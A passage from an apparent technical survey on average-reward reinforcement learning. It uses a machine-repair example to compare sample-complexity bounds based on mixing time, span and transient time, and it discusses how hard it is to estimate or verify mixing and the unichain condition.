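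To judge whether leaving a set is worthwhile, the learner has to keep sampling the actions that may lead out of it, either in a simulator or over several trajectories. The paper suggests that a learner could in principle also discover the possible transitions by exploring. However, an operator with only one machine would have to break it to observe that running it fast causes it to break.

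## How the bounds grow as an outcome becomes harder to reverse

Lowering the repair probability $r$ in the repair example makes a breakdown harder to reverse and changes nothing else. The table shows the quantities from the convergence theorems for average repair times of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and for the case where no repair is possible. The mismatch ratio compares the fraction of time the machine works under "always careful" and under "always fast".

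| Quantity | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.01$ | $r=0.001$ | $r=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing time of "always careful" | 14 | 138 | 1,386 | infinite |
| Its $\varepsilon$-return mixing time, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 160 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 1 |
| Mismatch ratio | 2 | 11 | 101 | infinite |
| Span of the optimal bias, $H$ | 8 | 80 | 800 | 0 |
| Longest expected transient time, $B$ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

The span follows from the bias of "always careful", the optimal policy in all four columns. For $r>0$, a working machine earns the gain of 0.8 at every step, so its bias is 0. A broken machine falls 0.8 short of the gain at each step for $1/r$ steps on average, so its bias is $-0.8/r$. The span is the difference between the two, $H=0.8/r$.

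The transient time $B$ is the largest expected number of steps a run spends in transient states, over all deterministic policies and starting states. For $r>0$, "always fast" has no transient states, but under "always careful" the broken state is transient. Leaving it takes $1/r$ steps on average, so $B=1/r$.

### From the mixing time to the span

The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of samples a learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose gain is within $\varepsilon$ of the best from every starting state. The following bounds assume a generative model (a simulator).

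*Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-reward MDPs* (Jin and Sidford, 2021) replaces the average-reward problem with a discounted one. If a policy has mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$, its discounted value multiplied by $1-\gamma$ differs from its gain by at most $3(1-\gamma)t_{\text{mix}}$. Jin and Sidford set $\gamma=1-\varepsilon/(9t_{\text{mix}})$, which keeps this difference to at most $\varepsilon/3$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows from about 2,500 steps at $r=0.1$ to about 250,000 at $r=0.001$.

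An existing algorithm solves the discounted problem to accuracy $\varepsilon_\gamma$ with about $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon_\gamma^2)$ samples per state-action pair. An accuracy of $\varepsilon_\gamma=\varepsilon/(3(1-\gamma))$ is enough, because multiplying by $1-\gamma$ reduces the error to $\varepsilon/3$. The number of samples per pair is therefore of order $1/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon^2)$, which is $t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon^3$.

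The extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$ arises because the general discounted bound assumes the worst case, in which the total reward of a run varies by as much as the whole horizon. Fast mixing limits this variation, and Wang and colleagues (2023) use this to reduce the number of samples to $t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon^2$ per state-action pair.

*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) obtains the same rate with the span in place of the mixing time. The proof divides a run into blocks of $H$ steps. The total reward within a block can vary by at most about $H$, and so can the value of the state where the block ends. Each block therefore adds at most order $H^2$ to the variance. About $1/((1-\gamma)H)$ blocks fit into the horizon, so the total variance is at most of order $H/(1-\gamma)$, compared with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$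 in the general bound.

The argument works for any weakly communicating MDP, even if some policies never mix. In the two-room example, "always stay" makes the uniform mixing time infinite, but the span is at most 1 because moving to the better room takes one step. The span is never more than eight times the uniform mixing time, so the newer bound is at worst a constant factor larger.

For general MDPs, Zurek and Chen prove a bound of order $(B+H)/\varepsilon^2$ samples per state-action pair. The $B$ term appears because a discounted learner needs a horizon about $B$ steps longer to account for which recurrent class a policy will end up in.

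These methods estimate the transition probabilities and then plan. Synchronous Q-learning keeps only a table of action values and updates every entry each round with one new sample. If the next-state distributions for all state-action pairs share a common component of weight $\beta$, Roger and colleagues bound the number of samples per pair by order $\beta^{-5}/\varepsilon^2$. Three of the five powers of $1/\beta$ come from slow contraction, and the other two come from the size of the action values, which can reach about $1/\beta$.

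Roger and colleagues also require the shared part to cover every state, but in the repair example it does not. However, their rate matches an earlier one by Zhang and colleagues (2021), which requires only that each exact update shrink errors by a fixed factor. That factor is $1-r$ here, so $\beta=r$.

The next table gives the number of samples per state-action pair for $\varepsilon=0.05$. It omits constants and logarithms, so the growth along a row is more informative than small differences between rows.

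| Bound | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.01$ | $r=0.001$ | $r=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon^3$ | 110,000 | 1.1 million | 11 million | infinite |
| $t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon^2$ | 5,600 | 55,000 | 550,000 | infinite |
| $H/\varepsilon^2$ | 3,200 | 32,000 | 320,000 | does not apply |
| $(B+H)/\varepsilon^2$ | 7,200 | 72,000 | 720,000 | 4,000 |
| $\beta^{-5}/\varepsilon^2$ | $4\times10^7$ | $4\times10^{12}$ | $4\times10^{17}$ | infinite |

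### Which bounds are tight

A bound is tight if no algorithm can guarantee a better one for all MDPs with the same mixing time, span or transient time. Jin and Sidford prove that the number of samples per state-action pair must grow at least as $t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon^2$. Wang and colleagues' upper bound matches this up to logarithmic factors, while Jin and Sidford's own upper bound is too high by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$.

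The environments in the lower-bound proof resemble the repair example. An operator chooses among several machines. The chosen machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, which happens with probability about $1/t_{\text{mix}}$ per step, and then it earns nothing. At each step there is about the same probability of a restart, which sends the operator back to choose again. One machine breaks less often than the others by a fraction of about $2\varepsilon$. To find it, the learner has to observe on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ breakdowns per machine, and each breakdown takes about $t_{\text{mix}}$ samples to observe.

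The span bound is tight too. In November 2026, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, removed the last logarithmic gap and settled the total at

$$\frac{SAH}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{SA}{\delta}$$

up to a constant factor, for $S$ states, $A$ actions, failure probability $\delta$ and $H\ge1$. Their lower bound applies to learners that fix the number of samples from each pair in advance. For learners that decide as they go, the known lower bounds lack the factor $\log(SA)$.

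Zurek and Chen's algorithm estimates every transition probability from its observed frequency and solves the resulting model. The proof is difficult because the estimated values depend on the same samples as the estimated probabilities, so the usual inequalities for independent samples do not apply. Earlier proofs used a grid of possible values for one state at a time. The grid had to become finer as the discount factor approached 1 or the data increased, which added logarithmic factors. Zurek and Chen found a quantity that always increases with the state's value, so they only need to check the two ends of an interval.

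They also show that solving the estimated model directly, without discounting, is optimal in terms of the diameter $D$, which is $1/r$ in the first three columns. The constants are large. For $r=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 95 percent confidence, this theorem requires about 100 million samples per pair.

The $\beta^{-5}$ bound is probably not tight. Roger and colleagues expect that a sharper analysis could reduce the fifth power to a fourth, as in discounted Q-learning. Even then, the guarantee for synchronous Q-learning would be far worse than those for the model-based methods, whose bounds grow only in proportion to $1/r$. Most of the growth in the last row therefore comes from the algorithm and its analysis. Roger and colleagues' comparison of methods also lists a bound with a factor of $2^{6K}$, where $K$ is the longest expected time to reach a common state. In the repair example $K=1/r$,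 which makes the factor about $10^{18}$ at $r=0.1$ and $10^{180}$ at $r=0.01$.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound of order $t_{\text{mix}}^2/\varepsilon^2$ per state-action pair for policies that must perform well in every environment in an uncertainty set. They call the dependence on $\varepsilon$ and the number of pairs optimal, but they do not show that the squared mixing time is necessary.

Tightness concerns the hardest MDP in a class, and the repair example is much easier than that. The learner only has to find out whether $r$ is below $4p$. If it draws 100 samples from each pair and compares the two estimates, it chooses careful running with probability above 99 percent in every column. Slow repairs make the choice easier here because they make fast running look worse.

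When the two policies are hard to rank, the learner does need more samples as the outcome becomes harder to reverse. Suppose $r=0.1$ and fast running breaks the machine with probability 0.03. Careful running is better by 0.03 per step, and the learner needs about 4,000 samples per pair to establish this with 95 percent confidence. If both probabilities are 100 times smaller, the gains are the same, but the learner needs about 400,000 samples because both events are so rare.

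### The jump at r = 0

When the repair probability $r$ is positive, the sum $B+H$ is $1.8/r$, so the guarantee weakens as repair becomes less likely. At $r=10^{-9}$, the sum is 1.8 billion, and the bound for $\varepsilon=0.05$ exceeds $7\times10^{11}$ samples per pair. At $r=0$, where the damage is permanent, the bound drops to 4,000 samples per pair.

The span drops because bias compares the reward from a state with the gain from that same state. As long as repair is possible, the optimal gain from the broken state is 0.8, so every step without reward counts as a loss of 0.8. At $r=0$, the optimal gain from the broken state is 0, which is also what a broken machine earns. Its bias is therefore 0, the same as that of a working machine, and $H$ does not reflect the 0.8 per step lost to the breakdown.

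The transient time changes for a different reason. At $r=0$, neither state is transient under "always careful", since a working machine keeps working and a broken one stays broken. The only transient state is now the working state under "always fast", which breaks the machine after 10 steps on average. So $B$ now measures how long "always fast" takes to break the machine instead of how long a repair takes.

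$B$ is the right quantity for a learner that has to recognize a trap. If fast running broke an unrepairable machine with probability 0.001, $B$ would be 1,000. A learner with 1,000 samples of fast running would see no breakdown 37 percent of the time. It would then estimate the gain of fast running as 1 and recommend a policy whose true gain is 0. Zurek and Chen (2024) use a similar example to show that the span alone cannot determine the sample complexity of general MDPs. They also prove that the number of samples required grows as $B/\varepsilon^2$ even among MDPs whose span is zero. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound that also grows in proportion to $B$ when the policy must satisfy a constraint.

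Zurek and Chen compare the learned policy with the best gain from each starting state separately, whereas the extension of E3 to multichain MDPs evaluates a policy by its worst starting state. At $r=0$, their theorem still guarantees a gain of at least $0.8-\varepsilon$ from a working machine. Only a policy that never runs a working machine fast can achieve this, so the guarantee excludes the harmful policies. The theorem gives no useful guarantee from a broken machine, because no policy can do well from there.

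In practice, the jump exaggerates the difference between a very rare repair and none. A learner with 4,000 samples of a broken machine would almost certainly see no repair in either case and would recommend the same policy. The guarantee differs, though, because for any $r>0$ it also requires the policy to earn close to 0.8 per step from a broken machine, even if the first repair takes a billion steps.

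Discounting removes the jump. With $\gamma=0.99$, the optimal values of the two states differ by

$$\frac{0.8}{1-\gamma+\gamma r},$$

which is 7.3, 40, 73 and 80 in the four columns. Zurek and Chen (2026) also prove a discounted bound that is proportional to this difference. It increases steadily as repairs become rarer and levels off once a repair takes much longer than the horizon of 100 steps. The jump appears only under the average criterion, which lets the run become infinitely long while $r$ stays fixed.

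### Simulators, recorded data and single runs

Sampling fast running 4,000 times produces about 400 breakdowns. These do no harm in a simulator, and the bound for general MDPs relies on their being harmless. Zurek and Chen (2024) say that without a simulator, low regret in general MDPs is "trivially impossible" because of traps.

An operator with one real machine has to wait for a repair after every breakdown. Trying fast running 100 times causes about ten breakdowns, so collecting the 100 tries takes about $100+10/r$ steps, which is 200 at $r=0.1$, 1,100 at $r=0.01$ and 10,100 at $r=0.001$. At $r=0$, the first breakdown ends data collection, and the chance of completing 100 tries by then is about 1 in 34,000. The number of steps needed to learn from a single run therefore rises without limit as $r$ falls and does not drop at $r=0$.

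Published bounds for single runs include the waiting time. For example, Roger and colleagues list a Q-learning bound by Chen (2025) that contains $\beta^{-5}$ and the inverse square of the smallest long-run frequency of a state-action pair. If repairs are rare and the operator chooses between careful and fast running at random, this frequency is roughly proportional to $r$, so the two factors together grow as $r^{-7}$.

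A third possibility is to learn from a fixed dataset. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) study this for weakly communicating MDPs in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*. They show that data on the states an optimal policy visits in the long run may not be enough, however much there is.

Suppose a broken machine can undergo one of two procedures, only one of which ever repairs it. Records from a careful operator whose machine has never broken contain no evidence about which procedure works. A learner can use these records to keep a working machine running, but it also has to return a good policy for a broken one.

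Zurek and colleagues prove that a limited amount of additional data solves the problem. For each state that the optimal policy eventually leaves for good, their theorem requires a number of samples of the policy's chosen action proportional to the square of a hitting time, ignoring logarithmic factors. The hitting time is the longest expected time that the optimal policy takes to reach some central state. In the repair example, the central state is the working one and the hitting time is $1/r$, so as $r$ shrinks, the number of samples required in the broken state grows from about 100 to 10,000 and then a million. At $r=0$ the hitting time is infinite and the theorem no longer applies.

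### Environments that mix slowly because they are large

A mixing time can also be long for reasons unrelated to damage. Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) study how mixing times grow as an environment gets larger in *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*. They consider families of MDPs in which some parameters, such as the number of tasks or the length of each task, grow in proportion to a scale factor. At least one region must keep interior states, from which the agent cannot leave the region in one step.

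Mixing times in such a family provably grow at least as fast as some positive power of the number of states. The proof uses the average time that an optimal policy spends in a region during one visit. As the region grows, each visit takes longer, and the chain cannot approach its long-run distribution until it has had time to move between regions. Markov chain theory counts polynomial growth as fast mixing, since some chains mix exponentially slowly, but mixing can still take impractically long for a reinforcement learning agent.

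Riemer and colleagues tested this by joining seven Atari games into one environment that switches to a random game after a fixed number of steps. They used pretrained policies, so they measured the mixing of good policies and not the learning process. The average $\varepsilon$-return mixing time grew linearly with the number of games and with the time spent on each. For a common research setup of six games with 50 million steps each, they estimate by extrapolation that it would take about 5 billion steps to measure the average reward to within 10 percent, and about 15 billion to within 5 percent.

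The mixing time can be this long even when no mistake is hard to undo, because the agent has to wait for the other games before it returns to the first. A mixing time in the billions may therefore come from slow recovery after a mistake, a large environment or a fixed schedule, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

A learner that updates its policy before a mixing time has passed gives too much weight to recent experience. Riemer and colleagues connect this to catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent loses its skill at earlier tasks while it learns a new one. In a grid world with up to 1,000 goals, their agent learned a single task almost perfectly within 10,000 steps. When it had many tasks and spent a long time on each, it did little better than moving at random.

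Their theory assumes that every policy has a single aperiodic recurrent class. They argue that this restriction is mild because adding a small constant $c$ to all transition probabilities and rescaling them makes the assumption true and changes each policy's gain only by an amount of order $c$. The argument holds for a policy that already has one recurrent class, but it fails for "always careful" at $r=0$. After the change, a working machine breaks and a broken one recovers with the same tiny probability, so the machine works half the time. However small $c$ is, the gain becomes 0.4 from both states, when it was originally 0.8 from working and 0 from broken. The mixing time becomes about $0.35/c$ and the span about $0.4/c$, so a smaller $c$ raises the sample bounds without bringing the gain closer to its original values.

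## Learning the mixing time and testing the assumption

Several learning algorithms, including E3, R-MAX and MDP-OOMD, take a mixing time as an input, but the operator of a new machine does not know it. Researchers have found ways to do without this input. Finding out whether the mixing time is finite is much harder.

### Trying one mixing time after another

Kearns and Singh remove the need to give E3 the mixing time by running the algorithm with $T=1$, then $T=2$, and so on. If one run with input $T$ takes $P(T)$ steps, all runs up to $T$ together take at most $T\,P(T)$, which is still polynomial. The learner then continues until later rewards outweigh the low rewards of the early runs. Since E3's bound grows as $T^5$, the runs up to $T$ together take about $T/6$ times as many steps as the last one. Doubling $T$ each time would take fewer steps, at most about 33 times as many as a single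 run with the right $T$.

The learner never determines which $T$ is right. After round $T$ it has a guarantee relative to policies that mix within $T$ steps, but a larger $T$ might still raise the benchmark, as $T=100{,}000$ does in the repair example with $r=0.0008$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. With $r=0$, the worst-start benchmark is 0 in every round, and the operator cannot tell that further rounds won't raise it.

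### Coupling from the past

Zahavy and colleagues use coupling from the past, a method by Propp and Wilson that draws a state exactly from the stationary distribution. The average reward over states drawn this way is an unbiased estimate of the gain.

A simpler method would start one simulated run in each state and wait until they all meet, but the state where they meet is a biased sample. Suppose that fast running breaks the machine half the time and that a repair always takes one step, which gives the chain Zahavy and colleagues use as their example. Under "always fast", two runs can meet only in the working state, because a broken machine always works at the next step. The method would therefore always return "working", although the machine works only two thirds of the time.

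Coupling from the past extends the simulation backward instead:

1. Draw a random next state for every state, and treat this as the last step before time zero.
2. If all states lead to the same state at time zero, return that state.
3. Otherwise, draw an earlier step in the same way, put it in front of the steps already drawn, and check again.

The result is the state that a run started infinitely long ago would be in at time zero. In the example, the last step leads both states to "working" with probability 1/2. Otherwise it swaps them, and the result depends on earlier steps. The probability of returning "working" is $\tfrac12+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{32}+\dots=\tfrac23$, which equals its stationary probability.

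The expected number of steps is of order $|S|\,t_{\text{mix}}$. A learner that knew the mixing time could get an approximate sample by running the chain once for a few mixing times, so the factor $|S|$ comes from not knowing it. Zahavy and colleagues also show that in some chains even two runs need at least $|S|\,t_{\text{mix}}/6$ steps on average to meet.

The method needs a generative model, and Zahavy and colleagues assume that every policy's chain is irreducible and aperiodic. Under "always careful" the method would still work for any $r>0$, taking 1,250 steps on average when $r=0.0008$. With $r=0$ each run stays where it started, and the method never returns an answer.

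### Random batch lengths

Without a simulator, the learner has to use correlated samples from a single run, which bias its updates. Averaging each update over a batch much longer than the mixing time removes most of the bias, but the mixing time is unknown.

Dorfman and Levy (2022), in *Adapting to Mixing Time in Stochastic Optimization with Markovian Data*, choose the batch length at random. For each update, the learner draws a number $J$ that equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. It then collects $2^J$ consecutive samples. If $\bar g_n$ is the average gradient over the first $n$ of them, the estimate is

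$$\hat g=\bar g_1+2^J\big(\bar g_{2^J}-\bar g_{2^{J-1}}\big).$$

If $2^J$ exceeds a cap $M$, the learner uses only $\bar g_1$.

The factor $2^J$ cancels the probability $2^{-J}$ of drawing that batch length, so in expectation the differences add up with equal weight and every average cancels except the longest. This technique is called multi-level Monte Carlo. With a cap of one million, the estimate has the same bias as an average over 524,288 samples, but the learner collects about 19 samples per update on average.

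The drawback is that the estimate is noisy, because long batches are rare and are multiplied by a large factor. If no gradient is longer than $G$, the expected squared length of the estimate is at most of order $G^2t_{\text{mix}}$, ignoring logarithms. The mixing time now affects the noise instead of the bias, and the learner can measure noise. Dorfman and Levy use AdaGrad, which divides the step size by the square root of the sum of all squared gradient lengths so far, so the steps shrink faster when mixing is slow.

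For convex problems, the error after $T$ updates is of order $\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}/T}$, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent with step size $1/\sqrt T$ has a bound of order $t_{\text{mix}}/\sqrt T$. For "always careful" with $r=0.0008$, whose mixing time is 1,733 steps, the first bound is smaller by a factor of about 42.

### What the random batches still assume

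Suttle, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Exponentially Fast Mixing in Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use the same estimator for the gain, the critic and the actor. They assume that for every policy there is a number of steps $k$ after which the state distributions from any two starting states overlap. In a finite MDP, this implies geometric convergence. Although their comparison of actor-critic methods lists fast mixing as "not required", they drop only the requirement that all policies share one rate.

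The average squared gradient in their analysis is at most of order

$$\frac{\tau\log M}{\sqrt T}+\frac{\tau\log M}{M},$$

plus an error due to imperfect features. Here $\tau$ is the longest mixing time among the policies that the learner uses during training. The second term does not shrink with more updates unless the cap $M$ grows too, and the analysis requires $M$ to be at least the mixing time. A fixed cap is therefore a guess at an upper bound on the mixing time. Suttle and colleagues also consider $M=\sqrt T$, which needs no guess but exceeds a mixing time of 1,733 only after about three million updates.

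This mixing condition holds for softmax policies even at $r=0$, as does the literal version of Wu and colleagues' assumption. Only a separate exploration assumption excludes $r=0$.

*Towards Global Optimality for Practical Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Patel, Suttle and colleagues, 2024) proves that the same algorithm approaches the optimal gain, apart from errors due to imperfect features and policy parameters. The remaining error is of order $\sqrt\tau/T^{1/4}$ if $M=\sqrt T$. The algorithm avoids the long epochs of Bai and colleagues' method, which take at least 6.6 billion steps even with a mixing time of 1 and a hitting time of 10. But the number of updates needed for a given accuracy still grows as $\tau^2$. In the repair example, the mixing time rises from 14 to 1,733 steps when $r$ falls from 0.1 to 0.0008, which multiplies the number of updates by about 15,000.

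Patel and colleagues again assume that every policy is ergodic and that the cap is at least the mixing time. Their experiment violates the second assumption because it uses a cap of 4 in a 15-by-15 grid, where runs from opposite corners cannot meet within four steps, so no policy mixes that fast. The algorithm still reached the goal more often than three alternatives, which suggests it can work when the theorem's assumptions do not all hold.

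Later papers extend the technique. *A Sharper Global Convergence Analysis for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines it with a natural actor-critic method, and *Stochastic-Constrained Stochastic Optimization with Markovian Data* (2023) adapts it to problems with constraints.

None of these methods requires knowing the mixing time, but they all require it to be finite. An operator can run the same program with the same settings whether $r$ is 0.0008 or 0. In the first case, the learner eventually becomes accurate, though the operator cannot calculate when. Even the method that Lee and colleagues designed for communicating MDPs, which needs no problem-specific inputs, assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other.

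### Checking the condition in a known model

Even someone who knows every transition probability may be unable to check the unichain condition. An MDP with 60 states and two actions has about $10^{18}$ deterministic policies, and any one of them could violate the condition by having two recurrent classes. Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, proved that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm.

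The proof translates a logic puzzle into an MDP. Solving the puzzle means assigning true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list is satisfied. An example of a clause is "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true". The policy's action sets the value of a variable in some states and selects one of the three parts of a clause in others. Two special states can belong to separate recurrent classes only if every selected part is true under the chosen values. A policy with two recurrent classes therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

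Uniform ergodicity is just as hard to check, because an MDP is unichain exactly when its lazy version is uniformly ergodic.

Tsitsiklis notes that the unichain condition can be tested in polynomial time for MDPs with deterministic transitions. Feinberg and Yang's *Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gave a polynomial-time test for MDPs with a state that either is recurrent under every deterministic policy or has an action that keeps the agent in place. The empty queue is a typical example of the first kind. The test deletes every action that might lead to this state, then repeatedly deletes every action that might lead to a state with no actions left. The MDP is unichain exactly when no other state has any actions left.

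The repair example qualifies because a working machine stays working if it is run carefully. If $r>0$, every action in the broken state can lead to the working state, so the test deletes all of these actions and the MDP is unichain. If $r=0$, the test deletes none of them and the MDP is not unichain.

Weak communication rules out traps under every reward function, and standard graph algorithms can easily check it in any known model. Tsitsiklis considers it the natural condition for the optimal gain to be the same from every state. If it fails, the optimal gain depends on the starting state for a set of reward functions with positive volume, not just for exceptional ones. The hard test therefore checks a stronger condition than is needed to rule out traps. But even the easy test requires knowing which transitions are possible, which in the repair example means knowing whether $r$ is zero.

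### Estimating a mixing time from one run

Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, study how well a learner can estimate the mixing time of a single policy. They assume the policy's Markov chain is irreducible, aperiodic and reversible, where reversible means that in the long run the chain moves between any two states equally often in both directions. They estimate its spectral gap $\gamma_*$, which is 1 minus the second-largest absolute value among the transition matrix's eigenvalues. The mixing time is roughly $1/\gamma_*$, up to a factor that depends on the logarithm of the smallest stationary probability $\mu_*$.

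The required length of the run depends on the state that the chain visits least. If that state's stationary probability $\mu_*$ may be as low as 0.0001, then for any estimator that uses at most 2,500 steps, there is a two-state chain on which its estimate of the spectral gap is off by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8, even though the chain mixes quickly.

Suppose an operator's machine breaks once in 10,000 steps on average. It has a 90 percent chance of running for 1,000 steps without breaking. The mixing time is 2 steps if $r=0.5$ and 136 steps if $r=0.01$, but the operator cannot tell which value is correct without seeing a breakdown. The better a policy avoids a state, the longer the operator waits for evidence about how hard that state is to leave. Under "always careful", the broken state has stationary probability zero, so these results no longer apply.

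*Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2022) extends the theory to non-reversible chains using a related quantity, the pseudo-spectral gap $\gamma_{\text{ps}}$. Estimating $\gamma_{\text{ps}}$ to within a constant factor takes about $1/(\gamma_{\text{ps}}\mu_*)$ steps, and no method can do substantially better in general. Zahavy and colleagues add that such an estimate covers only one policy, whereas uniform mixing concerns the slowest-mixing policy.

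A learner also needs a confidence interval for its estimate. Hsu and colleagues point out that the error bound for their basic estimator depends on the unknown $\gamma_*$ and $\mu_*$, so it can never rule out a spectral gap of zero. They instead estimate the transition probabilities out of each state separately, with an accuracy that depends only on the number of visits to that state. The resulting interval for the mixing time can be computed from the data alone, though the method still assumes that the true mixing time is finite.

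*Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (Wolfer and Alquier, 2024) proposes a quantity that is easier to estimate. It averages the distance to stationarity over starting states, weighted by their stationary probabilities, instead of taking the worst case. Estimating it to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of $t_{\text{mix}}|S|^2$ steps, with no factor of $1/\mu_*$. This average is useful when rare states do not matter, but it is the wrong measure when rare accidents do. The machine above with $r=0.01$ is broken only 1 percent of the time, so its average distance is below 1/4 from the start, even though a breakdown lasts 100 steps on average.

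### What the operator can learn about repairs

The repair example is the simplest case of this problem. Before the first breakdown, the probability of the operator's observations depends on the breakdown probability $p$ but not on $r$. A million steps of careful running without a breakdown are equally likely whether a repair would take two steps or be impossible. Any estimate of $r$ at this point therefore comes entirely from prior assumptions.

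Once the machine is broken, the probability of no repair in $n$ steps is $(1-r)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on $r$ is about $3/n$, the value at which this probability is 0.05. This gives a lower bound of about $0.46n$ on the mixing time of "always careful".

| Steps without a repair | Upper bound on $r$ | Lower bound on mixing time | Chance of no repair if $r=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 5 | 99% |
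| 100 | 0.030 | 47 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 463 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.00030 | 4,628 | 0.005% |

After 1,000 steps, the operator cannot reliably tell $r=0$ from $r=0.001$. Any rule for deciding between them from these data has error probabilities that sum to at least 0.37. After 10,000 steps, the operator can rule out 0.001 but not 0.0001. The first repair would prove that $r>0$. Until then, however long the operator waits, the data cannot prove that $r=0$ or give an upper bound on the mixing time, and the lower bound grows in proportion to the wait.

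This uncertainty does not always affect the choice of policy. With $p=0.1$, careful running is better whenever $r<0.4$, and six steps without a repair are enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that $r<0.4$. But the operator has to break the machine to observe those steps, and if $r=0$ the machine stays broken, so the operator can no longer run it carefully.

### Prior knowledge and simulators

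Operators rarely start with no information. An engineer may know how the machine works, and a manufacturer may have service records. If identical machines have the same repair probability $r$, watching 1,000 broken machines for three steps each provides as much evidence about $r$ as watching one for 3,000 steps. If $r=0.001$, the chance of seeing at least one repair is about 95 percent. The operator can then learn about repairs without breaking another machine.

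Hsu and colleagues note that a learner can test the mixing time efficiently if it can sample transitions from any state on request, as with a simulator or a reset.

This reply is convincing for systems that people understand well, such as a queue known to empty regularly under every policy. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the outside knowledge. Suppose two engineers consider only $r=0$ and $r=0.001$ possible, and both see 1,000 steps without a repair. If one engineer initially gave the two values equal probability, that engineer now thinks there is a 73 percent chance that the machine is beyond repair. If the other initially gave $r=0$ a probability of 1 percent, that probability is now just under 3 percent.

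A simulator depends on such judgments too, because someone has to choose its repair probability. If the designer enters 0.001 for a machine that nobody can repair, simulating more steps will only make the estimate of 0.001 more precise.
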